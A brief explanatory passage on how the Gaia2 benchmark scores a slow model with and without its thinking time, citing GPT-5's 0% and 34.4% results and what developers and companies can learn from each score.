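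Scoring a slow model both with and without its thinking time, as Gaia2 does, gives the clearest picture of it. GPT-5 scores 0% when thinking time counts and 34.4% when it doesn't. A developer who saw only the 0% might conclude that GPT-5 can't plan around deadlines, and a company that saw only the 34.4% might use it for work that it would do too late. Developers can use the score without thinking time to look for planning errors, but a company that needs a cab ordered within 25 seconds should use the score that includes it, measured on the servers the company intends to use.
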